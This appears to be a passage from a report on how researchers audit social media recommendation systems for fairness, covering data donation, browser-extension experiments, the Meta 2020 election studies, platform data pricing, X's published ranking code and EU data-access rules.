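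Training a model on real people's behaviour helps only somewhat. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded two volunteers as they watched short videos, interviewed them with an automated system, and trained a model to imitate each one. For one volunteer, the trained model mispredicted viewing time by 5.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.7 for an untrained model. But half of this person's views lasted 5 seconds or less, so the error was as long as a typical view. For the other volunteer, the average error was 19.1 seconds with or without training.

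These errors matter because viewing time influenced TikTok's recommendations more than anything else Mosnar and colleagues tested. Zhao and colleagues used their models on the Chinese video apps Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou. On Bilibili, the variety of recommended videos fell by 20 percent for one model and 40 percent for the other after 800 videos. The study had only two volunteers, so it cannot show whether the app treats any group of users worse than another.

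### Whether language models make audits affordable

The language model itself is cheap. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) reports a cost of about $0.52, for 287,000 tokens (short pieces of text), to check how one data broker handles people's requests to see their data. The automated system completed 81 percent of these checks. Morosini and colleagues' accounts responded to about 243,000 posts, which would cost about $440 at the same price per token if each response took 1,000 tokens. Even at ten times that price, the model would cost far less than the researchers' time.

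| Study | Scale | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues, YouTube | 100,000 browsers, no accounts | About 83,000 hours of viewing time |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, TikTok | 567 experiments, 323 usable | 21 phones, rented servers, 27 weeks of upkeep |
| Mosnar and colleagues, TikTok | Repeats of earlier studies | About nine person-months |
| Morosini and colleagues, X | 826 accounts | Internet connections in chosen states, email addresses, perhaps $440 for the language model |
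| Imana, Shen and colleagues, Meta ads | 72 ads | $1,440 in advertising |

Language models probably save the most money on labelling. Research assistants identified the languages in more than 10,000 YouTube videos themselves, whereas the TikTok team used models to label the transcripts of about 40,000. A small group can now analyse far more material than it could label by hand, provided it checks a sample of the results.

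Language models do much less to help auditors obtain accounts. Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts, but X's verification checks reduced the number to 826. They also paid for a service that made each account appear to connect from a home in the right state, and consulted a law clinic. Grants from the MacArthur Foundation and MIT supported the work. A university with this kind of support can afford such an audit, but a journalist or campaign group without technical staff would find it difficult.

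Even a well-funded university would struggle to detect small gaps. Detecting the difference between rates of 1.0 and 1.1 percent takes a total of about 17,900 accounts. The TikTok team produced 12 usable experiments a week, so it would need about 29 years. To finish in 27 weeks, it would need more than 1,100 phones and enough staff to reset all of them every week. The phones would cost about $350,000 at an assumed $300 each.

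## Studies that rely on users' own data

Test accounts can only approximate what a platform shows to real people, so some researchers collect data from users instead. In data donation, a user requests a copy of their data from the platform and gives part of it to researchers. Other researchers ask participants to install a browser extension that can record a feed as it loads or change its order.

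### Donated viewing histories

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and most large platforms now let users download it. For *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2023) built a website where TikTok users can share their copies with researchers. A participant requests the file in the TikTok app, waits a few days, and opens it on the website. Before anything leaves the participant's device, the software removes private messages, contact details and other identifying information. The participant then chooses which remaining parts to share.

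Collecting users' own data is more awkward than running an ordinary survey because participants have to wait for the platform to prepare it. In *Investigating Usage of TikTok for Information and Advice-Seeking*, Ur, Bryson and Jennings tell participants to save a link and come back when TikTok has prepared their file.

Zannettou and colleagues paid $5 for a viewing history, up to $11 for other records such as likes and searches, and $4 for a short survey. They paid 347 people a total of $6,900, or about $20 each. Facebook ads for the study added only about $200. The researchers saved $571 by using software that compared viewing histories and caught 31 duplicate or near-duplicate donations from people trying to get paid more than once.

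The donors' histories contained 9.2 million video views over 19 months. Donors watched an average of 107 videos on their first day on TikTok, and after 80 days the daily average was consistently above 200. The test accounts in the TikTok election audit lasted only a week, so they could not have shown such a change. But everyone who donated was still using TikTok, so the average leaves out people who lost interest.

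TikTok's file also leaves out how long users watched each video. It gives the video's address and the time they started watching. Zannettou and colleagues estimated viewing time from the time until the next video, and treated any gap of more than 105 seconds as a break. For two months, the files contained no likes from any donor. The files in a Washington Post project also lacked viewing times and did not show when users had marked a video "Not Interested", according to iPhone in Canada's *Study Reveals TikTok Algorithm Fuels Compulsive Viewing* (2025).

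Researchers have to collect descriptions of the videos separately, and some videos have disappeared by then. Zannettou and colleagues could not retrieve 17 percent of the videos in their study. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025), which paid $15 for each TikTok history, retrieved about 70 percent of the videos in each participant's history. If one group's videos are more likely to disappear, a provider-side audit will underestimate the attention that group received.

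Some donated data show what people chose to follow rather than what they saw. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, collected lists of followed pages and groups from 1,115 US users, along with their age, gender and ethnicity. They then gathered 193 million posts from a sample of these sources. Political posts made up 18 percent of the posts available to the average user, and the share was higher for people over 55 than for those under 25. These figures describe the available posts before Facebook ranked them. In 2021 and 2022, posts from followed sources accounted for only 30 to 40 percent of what people saw in their feeds. An auditor with both the available posts and the actual feeds for the same people could check whether ranking widened the gap between age groups.

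### Who takes part

Volunteers can differ greatly from the users a study is meant to represent. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their Facebook ads at adults in the United States, but 52 percent of the donors were in Africa, perhaps because the payment was worth more there. Only about 9 percent were over 34.

Studies that recruit people by appealing to their interest in the subject can end up with unrepresentative samples. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Politics on TikTok* analysed data donations from 681 people in Germany, mostly well-educated women in their twenties. About 80 percent voted for the Greens or the Left Party, which together won roughly a fifth of the vote in the 2025 federal election.

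Researchers can give more weight to people from under-represented groups, as Zaman and colleagues did, but this makes the results less precise. If the German donors were weighted to match the election result, about 136 people would represent four-fifths of voters, and the 681 donors would provide about as much information as a random sample of 210. Weighting also cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, conservatives who donate their history may watch different videos from those who refuse.

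Browser extensions may attract an even narrower group. Clément Henin, a researcher interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, argued that only auditing enthusiasts will install one. Researchers can reach other people by paying members of commercial survey panels, but only those willing to install a stranger's software for money will take part.

### Who sees the worst ads on Facebook

Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, used a browser extension to test whether some groups see more bad ads than others. They enrolled 184 people and recorded the ads in their Facebook feeds for three months each. Participants could earn up to $60, including a $10 bonus for staying to the end. Only 132 people contributed at least 30 ads, the minimum for inclusion in the analysis.

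The researchers and two hired students labelled 32,587 ads by hand. They classed an ad as problematic if it was deceptive, was clickbait, appeared to break Facebook's rules, or dealt with a sensitive subject such as loans or gambling. Monthly surveys supported this classification, as participants disliked about half of the deceptive ads they were asked about, compared with 29 percent of ordinary ones. A platform's logs would not contain these opinions unless the platform surveyed its users.

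Problematic ads made up about 12 percent of the ads the average participant saw. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share was 5.1 percentage points higher for people born before 1980 than for younger people, and 6.4 points lower for women than for other participants. Most of the difference for women came from financial ads. These ranged from expensive loans to savings accounts, so seeing fewer of them could be a benefit or a disadvantage.

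To separate Facebook's choices from advertisers' choices, Ali and colleagues looked at ads open to all US adults. Among these, the gap between older and younger people was 7.7 points (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 13). Advertisers' targeting cannot explain this gap, which the researchers attribute to Facebook's delivery algorithm. Competition could also have contributed, for instance if other advertisers bid more to reach young people.

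The results for ethnic groups are less certain. Black participants saw 1.3 points more clickbait than white participants, and Ali and colleagues conclude that this happened only with targeted ads. But the estimate for untargeted ads was almost the same, at 1.1 points. It was not statistically significant because there were fewer of these ads to analyse. Hispanic participants saw 2.8 points more deceptive ads among the untargeted ones, but only 16 of the 132 participants were Hispanic.

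### Changing the order of posts on X

Researchers can also use an extension to run experiments. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one to change what people saw on X during the 2024 US election campaign, without the company's help. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The figures below come from the 2024 version.

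Each time a participant loaded the personalised feed, X sent about 35 posts to the browser. The extension intercepted them and passed them to the researchers' server. There, one model picked out the political posts, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 checked each of these for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy. A post with at least four signs counted as polarising. For one random group, the server moved each polarising post down by its position times its number of signs times ten, so a post in third place with five signs dropped 150 places. Another group saw extra polarising posts, and each group had a control group whose feed stayed the same.

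The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left every feed unchanged for the first three. They measured how participants felt about the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer polarising posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with roughly three years of change in US public opinion. They took the final measurement the day after the experiment, so it is not known how long the effects lasted.

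Recruitment was wasteful. Across two survey companies, 5,626 people began the screening task and 1,256 finished the study.

| Stage | Bovitz | CloudResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Began screening | 4,293 | 1,333 |
| Installed the extension and opened X | 1,753 | 1,036 |
| Provided enough posts | 1,688 | 998 |
| Had enough political posts to be invited | 1,373 | 604 |
| Joined | 1,155 | 508 |
| Finished | 798 | 458 |

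Most of the participants lost early at Bovitz were using phones or unsupported browsers. CloudResearch lost fewer because the researchers could filter for desktop users in advance. Filtering saves money, but it does not make the sample more representative of X's users, most of whom are probably on phones.

The study was not a fairness audit, but it recorded one difference between groups. Before the researchers changed anything, 34 percent of the political posts in Republicans' feeds were polarising, compared with 29 percent in Democrats'. The researchers found no significant difference between the parties in how people responded to the changes, but only 425 participants were Republicans. Judging by the margin of error for the group that saw fewer polarising posts, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between parties only if it was at least about 6 degrees, nearly three times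 the average effect.

An auditor could use the same method to test a remedy for unfairness, moving posts by a neglected group of creators up the feed to see whether users liked them less. An offline experiment cannot show this. But an extension can only rearrange posts it already has. To add polarising posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds, because they had no access to X's full supply. If X had dropped a group's posts before sending the feed, the extension could not have restored them.

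### The cost per participant

| Study | Usable participants | Payment to each person | Payments per usable participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zannettou and colleagues, TikTok | 347 | $5 to $20 | About $20 |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | 1,256 | $0.50 for screening, $20 for finishing | About $21 |
| Ali and colleagues, Facebook ads | 132 of 184 enrolled | Up to $60 | At most $84 |

The figure for X assumes that the researchers paid the screening fee to everyone who provided enough posts. The Facebook figure assumes that all 184 people earned the full $60 and leaves out the small screening fee that some received.

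Paying participants is only part of the cost. For the X experiment, Piccardi and colleagues also needed a server that could rerank a feed in about three seconds, and they had to pay for GPT-3.5 and recruitment. At one minute per ad, labelling the ads in the Facebook study would have taken about 540 hours. Language models could now do much of this labelling, although Ali and colleagues avoided automation because identifying a deceptive ad often meant investigating the advertiser.

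### Which fairness questions a panel can answer

The number of participants limits these studies far more than the number of posts. Zannettou and colleagues had about 26,500 views per donor. If the correlation between views from the same person is 0.05, as in the earlier examples, each donor's history provides as much information as 20 independent views. The full set of 9.2 million views is then equivalent to about 6,900 independent views.

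At $20 per donor, detecting the large gap from those examples (rates of 10 and 15 percent) takes 68 donors and about $1,400 in payments. Detecting the small gap (1.0 and 1.1 percent) takes about 16,300 donors and $330,000. A large research grant could cover that, but every study described here ended with fewer than a tenth as many usable participants.

A panel of a few hundred to a thousand people can therefore answer questions about user-side fairness when the groups are large and the gap is wide, such as whether older people see more clickbait than younger people. With 132 participants, the Facebook study could reliably detect a gap of about 4 percentage points between those age groups in the share of problematic ads. For Hispanic participants compared with everyone else, the gap had to be about 6 points. Detecting a gap of 1 point would take about 1,000 people in each group and up to $168,000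 in payments for two groups. Studying older Hispanic women, or any other small intersecting group, would require a separate recruitment drive.

A panel can measure a gap between groups more easily than it can explain it. NYU Tandon's *What's in your TikTok feed?* reports that men were 12.5 percent more likely than women to see videos about Donald Trump, in data from the research project Cybersecurity for Democracy. Damon McCoy, who co-directs the project, said it was unclear how much of the difference came from the algorithm and how much from what people wanted to see. Test accounts can help answer that question, so the two methods work best together.

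Provider-side questions are harder to answer with donated data. The TikTok donors' 9.2 million views covered 4.9 million different videos, an average of fewer than two views per video, so a panel this small provides almost no information about how an individual creator is doing. Researchers can estimate the share of attention that a large group of creators receives if they can identify the group. They cannot determine whether that share is fair, because viewing records don't include how many posts the group made or the posts' relevance scores.

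### Why Facebook closed the Ad Observatory's accounts

Even when participants agree to share their feeds, the platform may object. Researchers at New York University built a browser extension called Ad Observer, which let Facebook users share the political ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why it showed them each ad. They published the results on the Ad Observatory website. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others connected with the project.

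Mike Clark, a product management director at Facebook, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021). He wrote that the extension broke the company's rules against automated data collection, evaded its detection systems, and gathered usernames, links to profiles and information about people who had not installed it. Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020 and sent a formal letter that October. It had also offered them its own data on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which they declined.

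The researchers replied through their lawyers, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Researchers, NYU, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook's Effort to Squelch Independent Research*. They said the extension collected limited, anonymous information from people who had agreed to share it, and that the other "users" Facebook wanted to protect were advertisers whose ads were already public. They also questioned the timing. Facebook had waited more than nine months after its letter, then closed the accounts hours after Edelson told the company that the team was studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol.

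The privacy dispute concerned both the data the extension could access and the data it collected. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook's FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* defended Facebook's concern, arguing that the extension had access to information about users' friends, who had not agreed to take part. But Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code twice before recommending the extension. According to Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*, the extension collected ads and their targeting information, but no personal posts or information about friends. The code review is the better evidence of what the researchers gathered. Facebook still had reason to worry about extensions in general, since few get such a review.

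Facebook's legal argument was weaker. Clark had linked the decision to the company's privacy obligations under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. By then, Facebook had acknowledged that the order did not require it to act.

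Facebook cut off the researchers' access to two of its own tools, its public ad library and CrowdTangle, which tracked public posts. It left the extension alone, The Markup reported. More than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got Facebook data through the project also lost access to it. Edelson and McCoy (2021) wrote in *Facebook is obstructing our work on disinformation. Other researchers could be next* that they had to suspend work on vaccine misinformation and the Capitol attack. Edelson had earlier used her access to find flaws in the ad library. Facebook offered its own data, but this was a poor substitute for that kind of work, because checking whether a company's records are complete requires a source the company does not control.

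Ali and colleagues based their extension on Ad Observer's code and began collecting ads in November 2021, three months after Facebook closed the Ad Observer researchers' accounts. They argued that the public benefit outweighed the breach of Facebook's terms, but acknowledged that platforms reserve the right to ban people who collect data in this way.

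## Joint studies, paid data access and published code

When Facebook closed the Ad Observer researchers' accounts in August 2021, it was working with 17 other academics on large studies of the 2020 US election. Platforms can also sell data to researchers or publish their code. In each case the company chooses what outsiders receive and can later withdraw it.

### The 2020 US election studies

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University chose 15 colleagues and began planning with Meta's researchers in March 2020. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, describes who did the work and who paid for it. Meta paid the participants and covered the costs of recruitment and data collection. It also changed participants' feeds and collected records of what they saw. NORC, a research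 organisation at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys. The academics took no money from Meta and paid for research assistants with grants from universities and foundations.

The academics had the final say over the analysis plans and the text of each paper. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*.

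Few universities could have paid for the Meta 2020 US election studies. Participants who completed every paid survey earned at least $55. If all 23,377 people in one experiment did so, payments for that experiment alone came to about $1.3 million. Recruitment also depended on Meta's reach. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that 14.6 million Facebook users saw an invitation and 193,880 agreed to take part.

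| What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|
| Gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed | They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but were not significantly less polarised |
| Removed reshared posts from some Facebook feeds | Users saw less political news and less from untrustworthy sources, with no significant change in polarisation |
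| Cut posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7 to 36.2 percent of some Facebook feeds | No measurable effect on eight political attitudes |
| Removed political ads for 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram users in the experiment, or left them in place for comparison | No detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout |
| Tracked political news links among 208 million US Facebook users | Liberals and conservatives were more separated in what they saw than in what they could have seen |

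The experiments could detect much smaller effects than outside studies can. Nearly 19 times as many people took part in the one on like-minded sources as completed Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether the change affected some kinds of user more than others. None of its 272 planned subgroup estimates was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

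The project studied misinformation, polarisation, political participation and attitudes to democracy rather than fairness, but it combined data that fairness audits usually lack. Participants stated their race in the surveys, and Meta had records of what the same people saw, so nobody had to guess race from surnames and postcodes.

The study of news links also compared everyone who could have seen a link with those who did. An auditor with these records could check whether one group of publishers reached a smaller share of its potential audience than another. Ranking would not explain the whole difference, since people also miss posts when they don't log in.

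### What Meta still controlled

Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was the project's independent observer. He attended 350 online meetings, interviewed 41 people and read drafts and internal documents. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model.

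Wagner explained his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). The academics never received raw data on individual users. They could check Meta's code, watch analyses on a shared screen and, in some cases, repeat them on Meta's system with identifying details removed. Meta also would not let them invent new features to test, so they could study only changes such as removing reshared posts.

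Outsiders also had to know what to ask for. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that such data would have been possible, and another team in the project turned out to be using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more.

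Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and they had told Wagner that these were the papers least likely to find large effects. The experiments were also quicker to analyse, which was an innocent reason to put them first. But most of the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation, and Wagner thought Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, claimed more in a statement than the papers showed.

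Some restrictions directly affected the results. Allcott and colleagues had planned to report how many minutes a day people used Facebook and Instagram, but Meta considered this sensitive business information and released only each person's use relative to the average.

Refusing Meta's money made the academics more independent, but many researchers could not afford to do the same. Wagner pointed out that the team had its own money for research assistants and a public relations firm, which experts in many other countries lack. The work was also slow. Allcott and colleagues published their paper on political ads in March 2026, more than five years after the election.

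Other researchers can apply to use the project's data. Princeton University says they must work in a controlled system run by the data archive ICPSR, and a lead researcher with the highest degree in their field must submit the application. This excludes most journalists and campaign groups.

### The emergency changes to Facebook's feed

The most serious dispute concerns the newest-first experiment, which Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* It ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in Facebook's usual feed than in the newest-first feed, so the algorithm seemed to protect users from misinformation.

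During the experiment, however, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the usual feed, partly to reduce false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Bagchi's team used a separate dataset from Meta and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election and stayed lower until March 2021.

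Election day came 40 days into the 91-day experiment. Suppose the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop, lasted for the remaining 51 days and did not affect the newest-first feed. Without them, the usual feed would have had about 32 percent less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, instead of 41 percent less. The algorithm would still have reduced misinformation, but by less than the paper suggested. This estimate is rough, and the true figure could be higher or lower, partly because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

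Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the replies. Guess and colleagues said their main conclusions stood, and that their results applied only to the algorithm Facebook used at the time. They had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner said Facebook had announced them, but the project's researchers had not discussed them widely.

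Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better while researchers are studying it. They do not show that Meta did this, and the election gave Meta an obvious other reason to change its algorithm. But a change made for either reason could distort a fairness audit. An audit of political fairness in those months would have measured an unusually strict system. The strictness probably affected conservative publishers most, because the study of news links found that most sources of misinformation had mainly conservative audiences.

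Munger argues in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that the Meta2020 studies produced precise estimates for platforms that change too quickly for anyone to repeat the work.

### What X charges for data

Most researchers never had a partnership with a platform and relied on its API instead. Twitter's access was unusually generous. According to the software vendor Zernio, its free academic programme, which began in 2021, gave approved university researchers up to 10 million posts a month. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) lists the prices Twitter charged afterwards.

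X has since changed its prices again, replacing its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model (Duong, 2026). TweetScout's *What the X (Twitter) API Actually Costs in 2026* (2026) gives the rates for March. By October, only pay-per-use and negotiated enterprise contracts remained, according to Xpoz (2026), a company that sells social media data.

| Plan | Price | Posts per month | Price per 1,000 posts |
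|---|---|---|---|
| Academic, until 2023 | Free | 10 million | $0 |
| Basic, from 2023 | $100 a month, later $200 | 10,000 at the $100 price | $10 at the $100 price |
| Pro, from 2023 | $5,000 a month | 2 million | $2.50 |
| Pay-per-use, March 2026 | $0.005 per post | Up to 2 million | $5 |
| Enterprise | About $42,000 a month or more | Negotiated | Varies |

The new pay-per-use system helps researchers who need little data. Collecting 10,000 posts now costs $50, half the original price of the Basic plan, and X's *How billing works* says there is no monthly minimum. But 2 million posts cost $10,000, twice as much as under the Pro plan. The monthly limit on pay-per-use is uncertain, because one version of X's enterprise page gives it as 3 million posts and another as 2 million.

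An auditor following 10,000 creators who each post five times a day would collect 1.5 million posts in a month. Those posts would have been free in 2022 and cost $7,500 at the March 2026 rate. They show how much each group of creators published, which donated viewing histories leave out, but not how the system distributed attention. Burnat and Davidson found that none of the four platforms they examined gave researchers measures of algorithmic amplification.

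Resellers are much cheaper. Xpoz puts the lowest reseller price at 5 cents per 1,000 posts, or $75 for the same month of data. But an auditor may not be able to check whether a reseller's data are complete, and a platform that disputes the findings is likely to point this out.

Platforms often cite privacy as a reason to restrict researchers' access to data. Burnat and Davidson conclude that the real motive is economic, because the same companies sell data to commercial partners. Privacy can justify checks on who receives data, but it does not explain why X charges a university thousands of dollars for posts it used to provide free.

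### CrowdTangle and the researchers who lost most

In November 2023, Meta launched the Meta Content Library to replace CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, which it closed in August 2024. The library is free, but applicants need the backing of a suitable institution. Faust and Arnaudo (2025), in *The World's Growing Information Black Box*, explain that applicants must submit a research question in advance and get approval from an ethics board. Most civil society groups, unlike universities, don't have such a board.

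Faust and Arnaudo surveyed groups around the world that check facts, investigate online abuse or monitor elections. Of the 28 that responded, 75 percent said research on platforms had become harder. More than 85 percent blamed changes at X, and 75 percent blamed changes at Facebook. At an Iraqi organisation, ten employees had used CrowdTangle, but only one got access to the new library. A Taiwanese respondent could not connect the library to software the group had already built. A researcher who had monitored Ugandan elections for more than ten years regretted having to spend grant money on data fees instead of analysis.

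Researchers in poorer countries face restrictions as well as costs. Faust and Arnaudo report that TikTok offers its research API only to researchers in the United States and Europe, so even a well-funded group in Uganda would be ineligible. To audit whether TikTok serves speakers of African languages well, the group would need test accounts, donated data or a partner abroad.

The total effect on research is unknown. The survey was small and unpublished, and groups with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Burnat and Davidson knew of no peer-reviewed estimate of how far research on X had declined. They name tools that stopped working, including Botometer, which estimated whether a Twitter account was automated. A count of published papers would understate the early effect, because researchers can keep publishing from data they collected before access ended.

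### Tracing X's code from the screen backwards

X published much of its recommender's code in March 2023 and released a major update in September 2025. Anyone can read the code without applying for access, but it is about 615,000 lines long. At 200 lines an hour, reading it all would take more than 3,000 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

Bekavac and Mayer avoided this with a method they call a backwards walk. They listed the features that X described as active or new, then traced each one back from the code that assembles the main feed to the data and models behind it. They stopped when they found the source or reached something X had not published. They used Anthropic's Claude models to help search the code and checked every claim about the code themselves.

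They also checked whether the main feed could reach each piece of code. This mattered because X had left old code in place. In 2023, the system boosted posts from authors with a paid blue badge, multiplying the posts' scores by 4 for the authors' followers and by 2 for other users. Some of that code is still in the files, but the 2025 feed never runs it. An auditor who missed this could have accused X of using a bonus it had dropped.

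Bekavac and Mayer sorted the parts of the system into four classes.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The rule and its settings | The feed drops posts more than 48 hours old before ranking |
| II: parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the settings X uses | The reduction in score for posts from accounts the user does not follow |
| III: interface only | A request to an outside model or service, and the kind of answer it returns | The main ranking model |
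| IV: opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra ways of reaching users |

The parts that matter most for ranking are mostly in the last three classes. X's feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of 15 predicted responses, a method similar to that of Instagram's Explore page. The published code sets all 30 weights to zero, and X supplies the real values separately.

These values can reverse a ranking. Suppose post A has a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, and post B has a 5 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.11 to B's 0.07. If a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, as it did according to a document that X released in 2023, B ranks higher, with 0.59 to A's 0.37. A group whose posts get more replies would benefit from the second setting, and an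 auditor cannot tell from the code which setting X uses.

### What Grok hides

The 2025 update added Grok, X's language model, to the recommender. When X switches this part on, the system attaches 13 pieces of information from Grok to each post. Four filters can then remove posts that Grok labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Other labels include "low quality" and "slop". The ranking model also uses some of Grok's output.

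The published code contains the filters but not Grok's instructions or its definition of spam. Suppose Grok wrongly labels 2 percent of posts in standard English as spam, but 4 percent of posts in a minority dialect. An auditor who reads the filter code will find nothing unfair, because the unequal treatment happens inside Grok and the filter applies the same rule to every post.

An auditor with access to Grok and its instructions could submit matched posts in both dialects and compare the error rates. To check a past decision, the auditor would also need the label that X stored at the time, because a language model can give different answers for the same post.

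Grok also labels posts as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for measurement, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the published code that contradicts this. The system can record how many posts of each kind it shows to each user, but this is off by default. If X has turned it on, the company has a continuous record of the political balance of people's feeds, similar to what Twitter had to measure specially for its amplification study. Outsiders cannot see that record or find out whether it exists.

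### Which fairness tests the code permits

An auditor can use the code to look for rules that treat groups differently by design, as the bonus for paid badges did in 2023, and for rules that apply to everyone but may disadvantage some creators. By default, the system multiplies the score of a post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75, and by 0.75 again if the post is a reply, which leaves the reply with 56 percent of its original score. One measure of how well a post matches a user's interests is available only for posts with at least nine likes. Both rules could make it harder for new creators to find an audience, though X may use different settings in practice.

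An auditor cannot measure the size of these effects from the code. It contains no viewing records, so the auditor cannot calculate a group's share of exposure or compare the quality of women's and men's recommendations. It also lacks the ranking model, which the auditor would need to calculate relevance scores. Bekavac and Mayer identified 13 missing pieces that the working code depends on. The table groups them by the fairness question each leaves open.

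| What is missing | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Two ranking models, the service that scores shared interests, and the data and settings behind reputation scores | Does one group's content score lower than similar content from another? |
| The 30 ranking weights, and the switches that turn features on | Whose style of posting does the system reward? |
| The process that produces Grok's labels, their definitions, and the identities of its topic categories | Does Grok mislabel some groups' posts more often? |
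| The list of evergreen posts and the contents of the evergreen video index | Whose posts get extra ways of reaching users? |
| The source of three kinds of verification badge | Who gets these badges? |
| The product behind the video carousel | How does X choose which creators' videos to show there? |

The paid badge shows why these gaps matter. Anyone could read the size of the badge's bonus in the 2023 code. In the 2025 code, the badge is one of the ranking model's inputs, so it may raise a post's score, lower it or make no difference. An auditor with the model could score the same posts with and without the badge, and the computing would cost very little by the earlier estimates. An auditor without the model could still use the code to plan an outside test, such as publishing similar posts from accounts with and without badges and comparing their reach.

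Even these conclusions apply only to the published code, since outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the same version. In 2023, Elon Musk said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but X has made only two substantial updates to these files since their release. In January 2026, X separately published a rewritten recommender, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. X's help pages still referred to the older code, but some of the study's findings may describe a system that X has replaced.

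### How much independence permission allows

Voluntary cooperation can give researchers both access and some independence. The academics in the election studies controlled what they wrote, and Wagner found their work trustworthy, but they did not control the data or changes to the system they were studying. People who read X's code need nobody's approval to publish, but they learn much less about what users see. Reddit's research programme is more restrictive than either because, according to Burnat and Davidson, its staff must review papers before publication.

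Checking the results later also depends on the company's permission. Bagchi and colleagues could question the newest-first experiment only because Meta had given researchers a second dataset. When they published their criticism in September 2024, Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to see how Facebook's feed was treating untrustworthy sources before that November's presidential election.

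## Data access as a legal right

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers data. It covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn, among others. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

Researchers may use the data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU or what platforms do to reduce them. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), these risks include harm to the right to non-discrimination, so a test of whether a job ad reaches women as often as men should qualify. A test of whether small creators get enough attention would have to be justified less directly, perhaps by appeal to freedom of expression.

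### Public and non-public data

Paragraph 12 of Article 40 covers public data, such as posts that anyone on the platform can see. Researchers apply to the platform itself, which judges whether they meet the conditions. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and ask only for what the research needs. Journalists and campaign groups can apply on the same terms as universities.

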